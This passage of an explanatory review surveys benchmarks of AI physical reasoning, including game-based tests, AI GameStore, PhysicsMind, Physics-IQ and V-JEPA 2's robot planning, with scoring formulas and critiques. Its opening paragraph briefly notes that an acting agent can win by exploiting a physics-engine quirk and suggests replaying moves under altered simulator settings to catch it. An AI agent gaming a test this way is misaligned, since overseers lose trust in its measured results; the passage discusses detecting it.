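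Checks like these remove scenes that depend on a quirk of the physics engine, but an agent that acts can still find a quirk in a scene that passes. Researchers could catch this by replaying the agent's winning move under slightly different simulator settings. A move that works only with one exact time step is probably exploiting the engine.

Contamination is a growing concern for models that train on much of the internet. Private test sets and newly generated items both help. New items stop a model from repeating answers it has seen, but a developer could still train it on thousands of other scenes from the same generator, which would make the new items a within-template test.

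Critics also point out that skill at a game may be narrow, as with the small model that mastered a single Interphyre level. Testing agents on new templates partly addresses this. Melnik and colleagues go further and suggest giving a single agent a collection of specialised tests. They sort these tests by four abilities: acting in a scene, recognising physical concepts, predicting what comes next, and using language. At the time of their survey, almost all agents targeted a single test.

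People come to these games with a lifetime of experience handling objects. That experience distorts comparisons of how fast people and programs learn, as it did for the DQN in Virtual Tools, but it is part of the standard when researchers test whether a model has an adult's everyday grasp of physics. Games with altered physical laws, such as those in *NovPhy*, would remove some of people's head start.

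### AI GameStore: a hundred games instead of one

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, propose a more ambitious answer to the problem of narrow skills. They would measure general intelligence by how well a system learns to play any game people might invent and enjoy, compared with people who get the same amount of play. Allen and Tenenbaum, who helped design Virtual Tools and OGRE, also worked on this paper.

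As a start, the team sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the computer game shop Steam, and selected 100 popular ones suited to a few minutes of play. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and human testers told it what to fix. This took about half an hour per game. The team has published 10% of the games and keeps the rest private.

The researchers rated every game from 0 to 5 on seven demands: physical reasoning, visual processing, coordination, memory, planning, working out how an unfamiliar game world behaves, and social reasoning. Three people rated each game separately and then settled their disagreements. Researchers can select the games at or above a given level of one demand and check whether models do worse as the level rises.

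The first experiment compared seven models with 106 people, each of whom played ten games for two minutes. The models couldn't react in real time, so the game paused every second while they chose their next moves. A model's score on a game is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's points}}{\text{median person's points}}$$

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. A model that matched people on half the games and got nowhere on the other half would have an overall score of $\sqrt{100 \times 1} = 10$.

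The best model scored 8.5% of the human level overall, but results varied by game. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, and on most of the others they reached 10% to 30% of the human score. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced.

The models struggled most with memory, planning and learning how a game world works. Physical reasoning was not among the three weakest areas, but the ratings can't isolate it. A game with a high physical rating may also need planning or quick coordination, and a model can fail it for any of those reasons. Melnik and colleagues prefer collections of specialised tests because tests that imitate the complexity of the world mix many concepts together. Failures on PHYRE are easier to diagnose than failures on AI GameStore, which covers a wider range of human abilities.

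### From simulated scenes to photographs and films

A few experiments measure how performance changes between simulated and real scenes. In one that Melnik and colleagues describe, Groth and colleagues trained image classifiers to judge whether simulated stacks of blocks were stable, then tested them on photographs of real stacked cubes. A classifier trained only on cubes scored 77.7% on simulated stacks and 74.7% on the photographs, so nearly all its accuracy carried over. Another, also trained on cylinders and spheres, scored higher in simulation (84.9%) but lower on the photographs (66.3%), so picking the classifier with the higher simulated score would have given worse results on real cubes.

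General models might find real scenes easier than simulated ones, because they don't train mainly on one simulator. Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PhysicsMind* with real tabletop scenes and matching simulated copies. The questions were about an object's centre of mass, the point at which it balances. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
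|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 32.5 |
| Grok 4 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 37.5 |

All five closed models did better on real scenes, and all four open ones did at least slightly better on simulated scenes. Mak and colleagues suggest that the closed models learned from web images, which look more like a real table than a stylised drawing. The rank correlation between the nine models' real and simulated scores is about 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

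Some of that disagreement is probably noise. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 questions per column, so a 2.5-point gap would be a single question and a score near 50% could easily be off by eight points. GPT-5's drop from 70% to 35% is too large to dismiss as noise. It also matters for interpreting DeepPHY and similar tests, because a general model's low score on stylised pictures may understate what it can do with real ones.

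Models that generate video mostly showed the opposite pattern. Mak and colleagues gave seven of them the opening frame and measured how well the predicted object overlapped with the actual one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Six did better on the simulated scenes. Veo 3.1, for example, scored 0.15 on simulated scenes and 0.02 on real film. Sora 2 was the exception, scoring 0.08 on simulated scenes and 0.16 on real film. All these scores are so low that the differences matter less than the models' general failure at the task.

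### Physics-IQ: do realistic videos obey physics?

Motamed and colleagues used their double set of films to build Physics-IQ, a test for video generators. Its 396 eight-second films cover solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism, and show each set-up from three angles. A model receives the three-second opening, or a single frame from it, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also receive a short description of the scene. In one film, a row of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck placed in the middle of it, and the model has to show the chain stopping at the duck.

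Four measurements compare the generated video with the real one. They cover where something moves, when it moves there, how much movement there is, and how far the pixels differ. The simplest is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area that moves in both videos}}{\text{area that moves in either video}}$$

Suppose 100 parts of the picture change in the real film and 80 change in the generated one, with 60 changing in both. The overlap is $60/(100+80-60) = 0.5$. Two takes of a real event overlap by only 0.68 on average, so the test counts 0.68 as a full score, and the model gets $0.5/0.68$, or about 74%, on this measure.

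VideoPoet scored highest of the eight model versions in the original experiment, with 29.5 out of 100 overall. OpenAI's first Sora scored lowest, with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. To measure realism, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked which was generated. Gemini correctly identified Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, which is close to guessing, compared with 86.9% for one version of Lumiere. In one obvious mistake, when a burning match touched water, Runway Gen 3 produced a realistic candle out of nowhere and lit it.

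Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism doesn't imply physical understanding. Sora's result supports that, but their claim that the two are uncorrelated is too strong. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.46 and wasn't statistically significant. With eight data points, only a magnitude above about 0.7 would have been significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a physical error.

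*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest published score had risen to 62.6 by June 2026. Their audit of the test shows how much the score can depend on things other than physics. Of the 198 films the models had to continue, 69 came with an unclear description. One described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating the ball's speed, and a model made the ball stop. In 59 films, something unrelated to the experiment registered as movement.

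Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement and changed the scoring so that every film counts equally. Clearer instructions alone raised Sora 2's score on the original scale from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera stopped moving. The ranking of six newer models also changed, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. All six scored between 25 and 35 on the corrected test, so they were still far from reproducing real events.

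A low score can still mislead, because the test counts only the filmed outcome as correct. If the filmed ball bounces off a duck to the right, a prediction that it bounces to the left may be just as plausible but counts as wrong. A plausibility test such as IntPhys avoids this problem but can't measure how close a prediction came to the actual outcome.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

A robot needs a model whose predictions are good enough to act on. V-JEPA 2 is unusual because its developers tried it on real robots and other researchers at Meta ran it on both versions of IntPhys. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the part that turns video into features and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. This predictor uses the current scene and a proposed movement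 to predict the features of the next frame.

The system plans from a picture of the goal. It searches for movements whose predicted result resembles that picture, carries out the first part of the plan, then looks again and repeats the search. It used this method to grasp unfamiliar objects and move them to new places with robot arms in two laboratories. It had no training data from either laboratory and no reward for the tasks.

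The same family of models barely beat guessing on IntPhys 2, so a model can evidently be useful for handling objects in simple ways even if it spots impossible events at close to chance. The robot's task was easier in several ways. The camera gave it a new picture after each movement, so it could correct a poor prediction before the error grew. For longer tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate goals. The robot also had little need to remember an object that had been out of sight for several seconds, which IntPhys 2 requires.

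The robot results don't show whether a model with a better IntPhys score would plan better. The original V-JEPA did better than V-JEPA 2 on the first IntPhys, so researchers could test this by training the same robot predictor on each model's features and comparing how well the resulting systems control a robot arm on the same tasks.
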